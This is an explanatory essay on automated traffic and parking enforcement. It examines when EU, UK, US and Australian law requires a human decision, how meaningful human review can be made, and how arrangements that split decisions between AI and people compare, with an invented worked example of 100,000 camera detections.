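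London's police already use a number as part of their test. They divide the city into hexagons 400 metres across and score each one by how many crimes occurred there over three years, how harmful they were and on how many days they happened. Each hexagon's score also depends on the scores of its neighbours. Under the policy, an area is a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its police district.

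This is more consistent than relying on an officer's hunch, and it gives the public some idea of where cameras may appear. But the top quarter is a relative measure, so if crime halved everywhere in London, the areas with the highest crime rates would still qualify. A fairly quiet street in a safe district can also count as a hotspot when a worse street in a dangerous district does not. The policy rightly makes the hotspot only a starting point, but an officer who sees a high score on the screen may treat the remaining steps as a formality.

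Automation also makes it easier to make a single decision about necessity for thousands of people. One authorisation in London already covers about 13,000 passers-by and 15,000 names, and software could easily extend it to every morning and every station. Software could also allow more individual attention. An officer who spent one minute on each name would need more than 250 hours, whereas a program could check every night whether each warrant was still in force.

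Using a large language model adds the risk that reasons come after the decision, as they did in DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment. An officer could decide to deploy the cameras and then ask a model to write the section on proportionality, which would probably mention privacy, protest and alternatives where a reviewer would expect them. The reviewer could not tell from the form whether anybody had seriously considered visiting the suspect's home.

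The same failures occur without computers, as the use of the Terrorism Act 2000 shows. The Act let senior officers authorise stops and searches without reasonable suspicion for up to 28 days at a time. In London, they renewed the authorisation continuously for years, for the whole city, and a minister confirmed each renewal. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that these powers violated Article 8, partly because an officer could search someone on a hunch alone.

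There are also hints of routine in how police use facial recognition. Some of London's watchlists from 2023 and 2024, each with about 10,000 to 17,000 names, were exactly the same size as lists for other places. Holgate and Farbey agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the police may have reused the lists, but they drew no legal conclusion because the claim was not about how officers applied the policy.

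It would be unfair to compare a flawed program with an ideal officer who weighs every deployment afresh. The police could show how much their authorising officers weigh deployments by publishing how many applications those officers refuse, and how often they shorten a watchlist or move a camera before approving one. The police could also submit an unannounced test application for a case where visiting the suspect's home would plainly be enough, and see whether the officer or the software refuses it.

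## When does the law require a human decision?

In the European Union, a computer may not normally fine someone on its own, although a national law can permit it. Some other rules let the computer decide first and give the person a human reviewer on request. Others require developers to make oversight possible, or require a named official to approve each penalty. These laws rarely require the person who looks at a case to ask why the driver was speeding, which is what matters for the hospital driver.

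### Bans on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a ban, so it applies even if nobody complains. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised the tax ministry that a fully automated fine plainly has legal effects. Selecting a case for a manual check does not, because the person's legal position stays the same. A camera may therefore flag a driver automatically, as long as a person properly decides whether to fine her.

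The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Only the last is much use to an authority that issues fines.

Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Its Article 11 bans fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them. The authorising law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention.

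| Penalty | Law that applies | When a computer may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch parking charge | GDPR, Article 22 | If national law allows it with suitable safeguards |
| Traffic fine from the police or another prosecuting authority | Usually the Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | If a law allows it and gives the driver at least a right to human intervention |
| Criminal charge | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | On the same condition, and the defendant also has the right to a fair trial |

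The traffic fine is the least certain of the three, because countries label traffic offences differently. In a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points, the Court of Justice held that the offences behind them counted as criminal in EU law, although Latvia classed them as administrative. The GDPR still applied, because the road safety agency was giving the data to the public and not prosecuting anyone. Which law applies therefore depends on both the offence and the purpose of using the data. Germany avoids much of this doubt by applying its version of the directive's rules to regulatory offences, which include ordinary speeding.

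Dutch law may allow parking charges to be fully automated. Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament that fully automated decisions are in principle not allowed. But the Dutch law that implements the GDPR lifts this ban for public bodies if the decision isn't based on *profiling*, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

The Dutch regulator's advice uses tax returns to show what counts as profiling. A computer is profiling people if it selects returns above a certain amount because people who declare that much tend to pose a risk, but not if it selects them because a different tax rate applies above that amount. Looking up a number plate in a payment register seems much closer to applying the tax rate. On that reasoning, a municipality could perhaps dismiss its reviewers and let the software issue parking charges.

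It would still need suitable safeguards, and the Dutch exemption contains none of its own. The regulator considers that the country's general administrative law, which requires careful preparation and sound reasons, can often supply them if officials apply it well, but officials have to assess this beforehand for each system. The regulator also says that an automated process must itself take account of the citizen's interests. A program that checks only whether someone has paid can't take account of the interests of the woman delivering a washing machine, which is a good argument against letting it decide alone.

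### When a score is already the decision

An organisation could try to avoid the ban by having software make a recommendation and an employee accept it. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

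The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency could decline to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan.

If the ruling's reasoning extends to cameras, a detection could count as the decision when reviewers nearly always turn it into a fine. Reviewers might approve nearly all detections simply because the radar is accurate, but a test with planted errors would show whether their involvement is meaningful.

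*SCHUFA* does not settle what happens when a reviewer checks one part of a case carefully but never considers another. In the hospital driver's case, the reviewer might enlarge the number plate, compare the car's colour and confirm the speed limit. A person would then have decided that she committed the offence, but she would be penalised without anyone considering whether she had an excuse.

### Would the scan-car reviewer count?

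On 23 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on *meaningful human intervention*, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. If the intervention is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated, so the ban doesn't apply. The guidance offers organisations practical help and creates no new legal duties.

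The Dutch Data Protection Authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation draft from that March, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human assessor who notices that he had a dentist's appointment. According to the draft, assessors may sometimes have to contact the person affected, and a decision may still count as solely automated if they have no room to judge whether they need further information.

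The Dutch parking reviewers do well on some points and badly on others. The table applies these points to a municipality where all review is remote.

| Question | The remote scan-car reviewer |
|---|---|
| Does the reviewer know more than the algorithm used? | Somewhat: photographs and often the car's registered colour and model |
| Does the reviewer have the driver's account? | No, it can arrive only with an objection |
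| Can the reviewer obtain missing facts? | Not by sending an officer to the car |
| Is there enough time? | No formal limit, but reportedly tens of images a minute |
| Can the reviewer reject the result? | Yes, by choosing not to impose the charge |

A reviewer who notices that the plate belongs to a different car is intervening meaningfully. In the case of the woman with the washing machine, the same reviewer lacks the one fact that matters and cannot get it, so the review should fail the test, however conscientious the reviewer is. A hybrid arrangement passes more easily, but only if reviewers can send an officer often enough and early enough to discover cases like hers.

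A poor review doesn't necessarily make her charge illegal. If the review doesn't count, the charge is a fully automated decision, which the Dutch exemption may permit. The municipality would then have to defend its safeguards instead of its reviewer. She might still win on the ground that the process ignored her interests.

The draft guidance also notes that developers choose which exceptions to include when they turn policy into code, and that an assessor can restore some of the nuance they left out. It therefore treats departing from the program as part of the assessor's job, which is useful when someone has an excuse. But the draft does not specify which excuses an assessor should accept, and it sensibly warns that assessors can bring in their own biases and that asking for more information can burden the person concerned.

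*Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) examines more than 100 tools that the Dutch tax administration uses to select cases. The administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. The regulator told it to also check whether the reported intervention was meaningful. Municipalities that use scan cars should check whether their human intervention is meaningful too.

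### Individual review of air passengers

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice set stricter requirements for security checks. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records, such as travel dates, itineraries and payment details, to a national unit that looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares the records with police databases and with criteria the unit set in advance. Staff must review every match individually before passing it on.

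This review was essential because, as the Court noted, human checks in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were false matches. National authorities must therefore give staff clear, objective criteria for the review, keep records so that others can check whether it was lawful, and, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the software's.

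The judges also objected to self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive requires the criteria to be set in advance. They were also concerned that AI can be too opaque for anyone to discover why it flagged a passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result in court.

The first problem is smaller for most camera software than it might seem, because engineers can train a model to recognise phones, test it, and leave it unchanged until the next approved update. A model that altered itself every night based on reviewers' decisions would be harder to defend under the Court's reasoning, although the ruling concerned only the passenger directive. Opacity also matters less when a reviewer can see the phone in the photograph. It would matter much more if software scored how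 believable a driver's excuse was, because the reviewer would have no comparable evidence to check.

The Court's ruling requires the criteria to take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. This helps an innocent passenger whose odd route has an ordinary explanation, such as visiting two relatives on the way home. It doesn't create a defence of necessity, because the reviewers assess whether somebody may be involved in serious crime, not whether breaking a rule was excusable. Legislators could reasonably apply the same idea to traffic cameras by requiring the system to collect evidence of possible excuses as well as of the offence.

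### A person on request

Laws often let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result when the automated decision is based on a contract or their consent. The article does not expressly extend this right to decisions authorised by national law, as government decisions usually are. For those, people depend on the safeguards in the national law. The Law Enforcement Directive is clearer because it makes human intervention the minimum safeguard.

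People can use such a right only if they know how the decision was made. The Court of Justice confirmed in early 2025 that they are entitled to an explanation of the logic and data behind an automated result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that a parking notice could explain the use of plate recognition, the place and time, how the system established that nobody had paid, what the human reviewer did, and the reason for the charge. The delivery driver would also benefit from a line telling her that loading may be an exception and what evidence to send.

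The United Kingdom has moved furthest towards human review on request. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and the equivalent rules for law enforcement. Organisations may now make most significant automated decisions without needing a specific exception. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so it still counts if a reviewer merely clicks through the cases.

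This is a substantial change for the police. British law previously banned them from making such decisions unless another law required or authorised it. The ban now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify someone, with some exceptions. Police can also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

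If British police could fully automate the hospital driver's fine, she would receive the notice, write back about the anaphylactic shock, and have a right to have a person consider her case. That is better than having a reviewer approve her photograph beforehand without knowing about the passenger. But drivers who didn't write back would get no human decision. The Act also does not specify how the reviewer should treat an emergency, so the outcome would depend on the ordinary law of duress and on the police's discretion.

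### The AI Act's duties to design and staff oversight

The EU's AI Act requires oversight of *high-risk* systems, a category defined mainly by a system's purpose. Ordinary cameras that detect speeding, phone use at the wheel or unpaid parking probably fall outside it. As *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains, the Act's law enforcement list covers systems that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, work as lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during criminal investigations. Measuring a car's speed is none of these, and a municipality collecting parking tax isn't investigating a crime.

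A system's classification can change with its use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises municipalities to check each use of a scan car separately, because a car could become high-risk if the police also used it for biometric identification in criminal investigations. Live facial recognition is already high-risk and is also subject to the restrictions in Article 5.

Software for handling excuses may well be more heavily regulated than the camera. If police used a large language model to judge whether the hospital driver's ambulance story was reliable, they could be evaluating evidence in a criminal case, which is on the list. A municipality that used the same model to judge the washing machine delivery story would probably not be covered. A program that only put letters mentioning a medical emergency in a separate pile might also be exempt, because the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory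 tasks unless the system profiles people. The *Typology* article warns that such exceptions could seriously endanger defendants' rights. The exemption seems sensible for sorting letters, provided a person still reads the letters in the other pile.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

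Nobody may act on a face match or other identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception makes sense when one officer has seconds to stop a suspect, but it removes the second check where a false match can lead to an arrest. Two people can also make the same mistake. Shaun Thompson looked enough like his brother to cause a false alert, so a second officer comparing the same two faces might have agreed with the first.

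Article 26 also covers searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or an independent administrative authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need permission to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. A search like the one that led to Angela Lipps would probably fall under that exception, since the investigators had a picture and wanted a name. Police still could not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the search result.

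The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including law enforcement and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the two-person rule doesn't protect people whom the police wrongly match. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 might not help a driver who has an excuse. It ensures that an overseer can reverse the system's output, but doesn't require anyone to gather facts the system never collected.

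### A named official

Some laws state who must approve a penalty. In England, the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 allows the police to post an offer of a fixed penalty if a constable has reason to believe the driver committed an offence. This keeps a police officer responsible, but the officer can have reason to believe the hospital driver was speeding without knowing anything about her passenger.

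The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 for camera fines, so the rules vary by state. In New York City, a technician inspects the images from a red-light camera and signs a certificate that is sufficient evidence of the violation unless the owner rebuts it. California lets cities hire contractors for much of the work on red-light cameras but requires law enforcement to review and approve each citation before it is sent.

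Florida's courts had to decide how much of the work the official must do personally. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), a private company sorted red-light images for the city of Aventura under written guidelines and forwarded possible violations to a police officer, who decided whether there was probable cause and whether to issue a citation. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the company could screen out images this way as long as the officer made those decisions.

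Florida's statute also lets an owner avoid the penalty by swearing that the car went through the red light to make way for an emergency vehicle, as part of a funeral procession, or because a police officer directed it. Officials may not fine a driver for turning right on red in a "careful and prudent manner" where right turns are allowed. This last exception is a standard, and an officer watching a video has most of the facts needed to apply it. The exceptions do not cover a private driver taking a dying passenger to hospital. She would have to rely on a general defence, if the court accepted one for this kind of violation, or on the officer's willingness to drop the case.

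In Australia, a more basic problem is whether a machine's output counts as a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to send a letter that appeared to waive some of the interest a taxpayer owed. The tax office later denied deciding to do so. A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision. Several federal laws avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as that of the responsible official. This makes clear who is accountable, but the official may never have seen the case.

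After the royal commission on Robodebt recommended reform, the Australian federal government began planning a general framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on it from November 2024, including how people could have a human review a decision. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by federal privacy law must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs play a substantial part. Neither measure would necessarily apply to speeding fines, because the states run the cameras and set the rules for their own police.

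A federal framework could still give the states a model, and Robodebt suggests what it should contain. A right to human review would not have been enough if the reviewer had accepted the averaged income and left each recipient to find old payslips. The law would also need to require the agency to look for the missing facts before it demanded money. For a speeding fine, the agency could simply ask every driver whether there was an emergency and give the answer to someone with the power to cancel the fine.

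## Should AI support the decision-maker or replace them?

Issuing a camera fine involves deciding whether the driver broke the rule, whether she had a good reason, and what should happen to her. An agency can give each decision to a person or a machine. In *decision support*, AI informs a person who makes the decision. In *replacement*, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Many programmes combine the two, for example when software measures the speed and a police officer decides whether to prosecute.

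### Five arrangements

With an *automatic penalty*, software issues the fine and a person looks at the case only if the driver appeals. This comes closest to replacing the decision-maker, and EU law normally bans it unless a national law allows it. With *confirmation*, the machine flags a case and a person approves or rejects it, as the Victorian and Dutch reviewers do.

When AI gives *advice*, a person gathers the facts and decides, and the AI helps by summarising a driver's letter or pointing out that an ambulance record is missing. Unlike someone who confirms a detection, the reviewer starts from the case itself rather than the machine's answer.

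A *one-way waiver* lets AI cancel a penalty but never impose one. If the hospital driver sent in her ambulance and hospital records, the software could cancel her fine at once. If it did not, her case would go to a person. Finally, with a *machine challenge*, a person decides first, and a machine makes the final decision if someone disputes the first one. For example, if a parking officer fined a driver who insisted that she had paid, the machine would check the payment register to resolve the dispute.

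| Arrangement | Who decides first | Who has the last word | Mistake most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty | Machine | Person, if the driver appeals | An excuse the driver never reports |
| Confirmation | Machine | Person | An excuse that isn't in the file |
| Advice | Person, with AI's help | Person | Bad advice that the person follows |
| One-way waiver | Machine, but only to cancel | Person, for every penalty | A false excuse that the software accepts |
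| Machine challenge | Person | Machine | A mistake that nobody disputes |

### Inefficiency on purpose

Hartzog and colleagues think an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve or even add inefficiency elsewhere in the process. They use "inefficiency" to mean the time, money and effort each case takes. They also want to preserve what they call indeterminacy, meaning room for a result that a program would not have produced.

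Their main reason is that legislators wrote many laws assuming the police would catch few offenders and let some of them go. The strictest approach would have given a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour on the commute the 52 programmers worked on. At most two police cars watched that route on a given day, and often none did. At $100 a ticket, the drive to work would cost over $50,000, which no legislature can have intended.

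One proposal is to place people "downstream" of whatever the agency automates. If cameras watch for violations, people should review what the cameras flag. If software also decides who is guilty, a person should check its conclusion, and if the penalty is automatic too, people should hear the appeals. Iowa City drafted a stricter rule that barred the city from using automatic traffic cameras unless an officer was at the scene, saw the violation and personally issued the ticket.

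A reviewer who takes time over each case can reject many of them. Steve Silva, an officer in Modesto, California, personally approved every red-light ticket in the city and rejected about 20% of the cases that the camera company sent him. He usually had about 40 cases each morning and spent a few hours on them. If he spent three hours, that was four and a half minutes per case, far longer than the Dutch parking reviewers reportedly take. He dismissed cases when he couldn't identify the driver or when a large vehicle hid the line on the road, but he too had only pictures to judge from.

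The theory is most convincing as a way to limit how much the state punishes people overall. It does less for people with excuses, because inefficiency spares drivers mostly by luck. If the police catch one speeding driver in 500, someone rushing to the hospital will almost certainly escape a fine, but so will someone racing a friend. Hartzog and colleagues also count public countermeasures, such as masks against facial recognition, as a useful source of inefficiency. These help the people who are best at hiding, who aren't necessarily those with the best reasons. Indeterminacy is the more valuable half of the theory, if the person who can depart from the program also knows why she should.

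### Mercy, accountability and lost skills

People can show mercy in situations that no rule covers. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato, who thought no law could prescribe what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ. Suppose a father speeds because his daughter's school has phoned to say she is ill and frightened. Nobody is at risk of death or serious injury, so the English defence of duress would fail, but a police officer could still let him off with a warning. An LLM could be told to do the same, although the models of 2024 and 2025 made exceptions less readily than the public did.

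A human decision-maker can also be held responsible. A court can ask an official why she rejected an excuse, and her employer can discipline her if she never read it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on more of the work of interpreting and administering law, and points out that this would challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. This is a reason to have a person answer for each penalty, but an official's signature achieves little if she signs 2,000 fines a day and can't explain any of them.

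The law professor Elizabeth Joh describes a slower harm, deskilling, in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*. Workers are deskilled when machines take over their job and they lose the skills and knowledge it requires. In an example from the 1950s, a metalworker who used to file parts by hand switches to operating a machine and gradually forgets how to do the work. Traffic stops are the most common way Americans come into contact with the police. If cameras replace these stops, officers will get less practice listening to ordinary people explain themselves.

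Joh expects this to have effects beyond traffic. American courts often defer to the police about what counts as suspicious, citing officers' special training and experience. That deference would be harder to justify if software did most of the noticing. Small departments might keep only a few officers to supervise the machines. The police would also lose many of the everyday encounters in which they can earn people's trust. She accepts that automation could reduce crime and unnecessary police violence, and free officers from paperwork to spend more time with the public.

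This is a forecast, and Joh doesn't measure whether officers have already lost skills. Automation could either strengthen or weaken officials' ability to judge excuses. An official who handled every medical objection in a large city would see more emergencies in a month than a patrol officer sees in years, and could become very good at judging them. But a reviewer who only confirms photographs never hears an explanation, and so can't get better at assessing one. The risk of deskilling therefore seems greatest when an agency keeps people but gives them nothing to judge.

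### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

An officer who can excuse a driver rushing to the hospital can also excuse people he likes and fine people he doesn't. Hartzog and colleagues concede this, quoting Joh's warning that stereotyping by police is especially dangerous because of their authority. Police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, and repeatedly singling people out alienates whole communities. Automated enforcement would remove many of those stops.

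Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found direct evidence of unequal leniency in speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers often gave drivers a discount by writing down a speed just below the threshold for a higher fine. Minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount, and the researchers estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. The same discretion allows officers to be lenient with a driver who has a good excuse.

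Speed cameras appear to produce less racial disparity than police stops. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu et al., 2024) compared camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with the drivers who used each road. Where half the drivers were black, black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. The comparison is imperfect because the police stop people for many reasons other than speeding. The placement of cameras can also be unfair, even if each one treats every car alike. If a city puts eight of its ten cameras in one district, the people who live there will get most of the fines.

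Decision-makers can be inconsistent without being prejudiced against a particular group. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, mentions that some US officials who decide disability benefit claims grant 10% of them, while others grant 90%. A claimant's income for years may therefore depend on which official decides the claim.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar differences among 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 hearings at which a magistrate decided whether to release a defendant without requiring cash bail. Small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and previous warrants, could reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions. But different magistrates seemed to follow different trees. In similar cases, a magistrate's decision matched their own earlier ones 76% of the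 time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

Magistrates refused this kind of release in 82.5% of all cases, and two people who refused at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. So the 55% can't describe a typical pair of magistrates and a typical case, unless the two magistrates' release rates differed greatly. The researchers also matched cases using court data, so two defendants who looked alike on paper may have told the court very different things. Even so, a gap between 76% and 55% is hard to explain if magistrates were all applying the same standard.

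Software that applied one standard would at least treat identical cases the same way. An auditor could also rerun thousands of cases with one fact changed, such as the driver's postcode, to see which results differed, but could not rerun a police officer's past stops this way.

### Engstrom's realist view

Engstrom argues that automation both causes and cures error and bias, so it should be compared with the officials it would replace. Police software that predicts where crime will happen can repeatedly send officers to the same streets. Without it, they would rely on hunches, which may be better or a lot worse. A biased algorithm can harm far more people than one biased official, but it is also "perfectible at scale", since one correction changes every later decision.

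He expects legislators to pass few sweeping restrictions on government AI, because there will be a success story to set against every scandal. He also thinks critics worry too much about the most advanced systems. Many failures like Michigan's MiDAS program, which wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud, came from simple hard-coded rules. Robodebt also used a simple rule, which did little more than divide annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings.

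American courts are also a weak check on how agencies choose whom to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce a law, and later cases extended this protection to nearly all enforcement decisions. Engstrom concludes that almost any lawsuit against an algorithm that selects targets would fail. People can still contest a penalty, but as with the Dutch parking objections, winning one case does little to fix the system.

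Two of his examples from the US Social Security Administration suggest how an agency could divide the work. In 1983, the Supreme Court allowed the Administration to decide disability claims with a grid, a table that turns facts about a person's disability and previous work into a yes or no. The Administration still had to let claimants present their own circumstances first. More recently, it built AI software that checks judges' draft decisions for errors.

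Calling a tool "perfectible" means that an agency could improve it, but somebody has to find the fault and pay to fix it. Engstrom himself warns that thousands of smaller government bodies lack the technical staff to oversee the tools they buy.

### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions offer better evidence about whole systems than traffic enforcement does. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and researchers can compare their decisions with a computer's predictions.

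In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had decided which defendants to release. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court. Crime would have fallen by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Manchanda and colleagues note that the simulated policy also reduced racial disparities.

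This was a simulation, and no judge used the model. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it from differences between lenient and strict judges. A judge may also care about things the model was not built to predict, such as the welfare of a defendant's children or the safety of a particular witness.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The remaining 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

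Removing judges' power to override would have improved decisions on average, but it would also have removed the best decisions. A court that tracked each judge's record could keep the valuable overrides by learning what the successful judges do and teaching it to the others. The study covers bail decisions in one setting, where success means predicting behaviour. Deciding whether a driver had a good excuse is a different task, in which the missing information is likely to matter more.

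Evidence from Texas magistrates provides some support for this. Manchanda and colleagues also looked for decisions that none of their best simple models could reproduce, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. They read the hearing records for a sample of these, and in every case the cause was a clerical error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data did not contain. These apparent exceptions came from errors or gaps in the file, as they did when child protection staff in Allegheny County overrode mistaken risk scores.

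### When the machine has the last word

Major League Baseball has adopted a machine challenge. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the *strike zone*, an invisible box above home plate between the batter's knees and chest. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. From the 2026 season, umpires call every pitch, but a team can challenge a call. A system with 12 high-speed cameras then checks the ball's path, and the result is final. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice in a game.

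The league also tried letting the machine call every pitch. *Inside Baseball* reports a 2024 league survey in which 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and only 8% wanted full automation. Fans were more open to full automation, at 23%, but 47% preferred challenges. One reason is that umpires' mistakes are part of the game. Catchers practise moving a borderline pitch back towards the zone so that it looks like a strike, a skill that would be useless if a machine made every call.

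Even baseball's strike zone, a simple rule, took seven years to automate. The rulebook measures the zone from the batter's stance, which the cameras could not track reliably, so the league now sets it between 27% and 53.5% of the batter's standing height. Early versions also used the rulebook's three-dimensional zone and called some curveballs strikes because they clipped its edge. Umpires had rarely called those pitches strikes, and players complained. The league replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat plane midway between the front and back of the plate, so the automated system, which has the final say, now applies a different rule from the written one.

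League officials have put the machine's median error at 0.17 inches, or about 4 millimetres. A website that rates major league umpires found that individual umpires got between 4% and 9% of their calls wrong in 2025. Yet in the highest minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, covering roughly 1% of pitches. These figures come from different leagues, but they suggest that many wrong calls stand because nobody challenges them.

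Letting people appeal a human's call to a machine suits baseball because the dispute is about where the ball went, which cameras can measure better than people can, and the reason a pitch missed the zone doesn't matter. It would also suit a dispute about whether a driver paid for parking or which speed limit was in force. It would be useless for the hospital driver, because if an officer let her off and someone appealed to the camera, the camera would only show that she was driving at 92.

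Limiting the number of challenges would also be harder to justify for fines than in baseball. The Zwolle resident with nine wrongful fines could keep objecting, because successful objections would not count against the limit. But a driver who lost two weak objections could not raise a strong third one. Baseball teams also see every call and know at once when to complain, whereas drivers may not hear about a fine for days.

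The researchers formally interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, but no active umpires or players, and they finished before the system's first regular season. Several executives said some umpires would prefer full automation because the challenge system exposes their mistakes in public. Police officers might feel the same if they could be overruled on a screen in front of the driver.

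### 100,000 invented detections

The numbers in this comparison are invented to show how the arrangements could differ. Suppose cameras correctly detect 100,000 offences, and 5,000 of the drivers had a valid excuse.

With automatic fines, 20% of the 5,000 excused drivers appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed. That cancels 900 fines and leaves 4,100 excused drivers paying. If a person looks at each image first and spots 10% of the excuses, 500 of these drivers never receive a fine. With the same appeal and success rates among the other 4,500, appeals cancel 810 fines and leave 3,690 excused drivers paying. At ten seconds an image, this review takes 278 hours.

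Now suppose the agency asks every driver for an explanation before deciding. Of the excused drivers, 60% reply and reviewers believe 90% of them, so 2,300 excused drivers still receive a fine. But 10% of the other 95,000 drivers send a false excuse and reviewers believe 20% of those, so 1,900 offenders escape. Reviewing all 12,500 explanations takes 1,042 hours at five minutes each.

| Arrangement | Wrongful fines left | Offenders who escape with a false excuse | Review time before the fine |
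|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fine, then appeal | 4,100 | Not counted | None |
| Image review, then appeal | 3,690 | Not counted | 278 hours |
| Explanation before the fine | 2,300 | 1,900 | 1,042 hours |
| The same, but AI grants clear claims | 2,300 | 1,900 | 852 hours |

Asking for explanations takes almost four times as long as reviewing images, but it prevents more wrongful fines for the time spent. Compared with automatic fines, it takes about 35 minutes of work per wrongful fine prevented, against 41 minutes for image review. The table slightly understates the benefit of asking for explanations, because wrongful fines would fall from 2,300 to 1,886 if drivers could still appeal afterwards at the same rates. It also leaves out the time appeals take and the false excuses they attract under the first two arrangements.

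The whole advantage comes from more drivers replying than appealing. If only 20% of the drivers with an excuse answered the agency's question, the same share as appeal, 4,100 of them would still pay the fine. More people would plausibly answer a simple question soon after the journey than contest a fine, but an agency should check this before relying on it. The replies also need to be honest. If 40% of the drivers without an excuse invented one, 7,600 offenders would avoid a fine and the review would take over 3,400 hours.

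The table's last row adds a one-way waiver, in which AI grants the clearest claims and people see only the ones it proposes to refuse. Suppose it grants 1,800 genuine claims and 475 false ones. Reviewers would have believed all of these anyway, so the outcomes don't change, but people read 10,225 claims instead of 12,500. This saves 190 hours, or 18%. The saving isn't larger because most of the claims are false, and people still have to examine nearly all of those.

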